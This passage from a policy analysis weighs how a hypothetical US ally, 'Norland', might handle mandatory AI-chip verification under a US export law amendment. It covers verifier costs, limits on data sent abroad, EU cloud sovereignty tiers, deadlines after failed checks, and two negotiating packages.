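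Staff would cost much more than the servers. The IAPS estimates work out at $25,000 a year per server, so three in Norland would cost about $75,000 a year. A team of twenty at $150,000 each would cost $3 million a year, or 0.15% of the price of the chips. Norland could probably afford that, while a smaller ally might share a verifier with its neighbours.

Norland could run the routine checks and let American officials test a random sample of perhaps 300 chips each quarter. Washington would have some protection against a dishonest national agency without receiving daily records of every chip. No ally is publicly known to have proposed this, and Washington could still object that a government helping smugglers would tamper with the sample.

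Technical standards may settle whose verifier is used before diplomats do. Under the June amendment, the first checks must use techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, which favours Nvidia's existing software. Operators will also build their procedures around that software's format. An ally that wants its own verifier should send engineers to the standards bodies now and start a trial on a few hundred recent chips, so that it can show the Commerce Department a working system by September. Otherwise the department could reasonably conclude that Nvidia's verifier is the only practical one.

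### What data may leave the country

A verifier could send Washington every measurement it collects, a short record for each chip, or only a statement that all the chips are accounted for. Detailed records make it easier to investigate smuggling but give spies more to steal. Belfield describes a method for detecting undeclared training runs in which an auditor sends challenges to randomly chosen chips and learns only whether each one is in use.

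The CLOUD Act applies to any records an American company holds, even if they are stored in Norland. Norland would be better protected if a national agency kept the records and the law limited what that agency could send abroad. For each civilian chip, the law might let the agency share an identity number, the country and the result of the check, but not utilisation data or customer names.

The EU has gone furthest towards setting rules of this kind. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would create four levels of assurance for cloud services that public bodies buy, as Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) explains:

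- Level 1 requires providers to store and process data on infrastructure in the EU.
- Level 2 adds demonstrated independence from other countries and openness about the software supply chain.
- Level 3 requires EU ownership and control, although the Commission may recognise some foreign providers.
- Level 4 requires full control of the software supply chain and no interference from a country outside the EU.

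Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has said that the CLOUD Act makes it "difficult to reach" the stricter requirements. Compulsory chip checks could make them even harder to meet, because a European company seeking Level 4 would have to show that it was free of foreign interference while an American supplier's software reported on its machines. The Commission could exempt such checks or require a European verifier, but it does not appear to have addressed the conflict publicly.

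Timing affects how useful European law will be. The June amendment allows flexibility for national data laws and tells the Commerce Department to ask the public how companies should share information securely. The EU proposal still has to pass, which Pinsent Masons expects could take a long time. If it has not passed by autumn 2027, the EU will have to rely mainly on its existing privacy law, which protects personal data and so usually doesn't cover a chip's serial number.

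### What should follow a failed check

Most failed checks at Norland's site would probably have innocent causes. If 225 chips break each year and each takes three weeks to replace, about 13 would be unresponsive on any given day. If the operator had to report every unresponsive chip within two days, BIS would receive about four reports a week from this site. A 30-day limit would avoid nearly all of these reports, but would give a thief a month to move stolen chips.

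Norland could propose deadlines that depend on the kind of failure. The operator would have 30 days to explain why a few chips had stopped reporting, but only one day if more than 50 stopped at the same time or if there were signs of tampering. If the explanation was unconvincing, an agreed auditor would visit. American officials could delay new shipments only after that visit, unless there was strong evidence of theft.

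The ally also needs a way to appeal. American courts would probably offer little help, so Norland would have to negotiate its own procedure. A small joint panel could rule within 30 days, while spare parts continued to arrive. Washington would probably resist a binding panel on a matter of national security, but it might accept one that could only publish its findings. Publication would at least make an arbitrary decision more embarrassing.

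Automatic shutdown would make stolen chips useless, but a damaged cable could stop all 50,000 chips from reporting at once, and a hospital could then lose its computers because of a network fault. Norland should reject any arrangement that shuts down a delivered chip without a human decision and a chance to respond. Current chips can't enforce automatic shutdown, so refusing it now would not require removing an existing feature. None of the governments discussed here is known to have published a position on failed checks. If they say nothing before the final rule, the Commerce Department will decide what counts as a "reasonable time" without knowing what allied operators need.

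### Two packages for Norland

Norland could reasonably combine these choices in either of two ways. Both packages include the contract terms above and reject automatic shutdown.

| Decision | Trade verification for supply | Comply with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Position on checks | Offers them early, in return for written supply terms | Accepts only what US law requires, and asks for yearly audits |
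| Bargaining | Alone first, then invites others to join | With other allies from the start |
| National rules | Export permits, resale reports and customer records | Export permits only |
| Defence chips | A cleared auditor counts them | Early delivery, and an audit only if required |
| Verifier | National agency, with American spot checks | Approved auditor, and no continuous checks |
| Data sent abroad | Identity, country and result for each civilian chip | The auditor's overall result |
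| Failed check | Agreed time limits and a joint panel | The American procedure, with a request for 30 days to answer |

The first package costs Norland at least $3 million a year and gives Washington regular information about 40,000 chips. In return, Norland gets some protection for its $1.2 billion order in 2028 and for later generations of chips. This package is the better choice if Washington has doubts about Norland's controls, as it did about Poland's in 2025, and if American officials will put the supply terms in writing. It also suits a country that expects to buy every year or two, because frequent buyers have the most to lose from new restrictions.

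The second package suits a country in Japan's position, which already buys freely and would gain little from further proof. It is also better for an ally whose location records would reveal more because it is close to China or Russia, and for any ally to which Washington offers only a promise to try. Its main weakness is that the 2028 batch would arrive under whatever rules applied by then. The ally would need enough spares and older chips to manage if that delivery were late.

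If Norland isn't sure which situation it is in, it should begin with the second package and prepare the national verifier anyway. It could move to the first package as soon as Washington made a serious offer, but it could never take back records it had already sent. It can't wait indefinitely, because starting the checks early is worth nothing to Washington once the final rule requires them.
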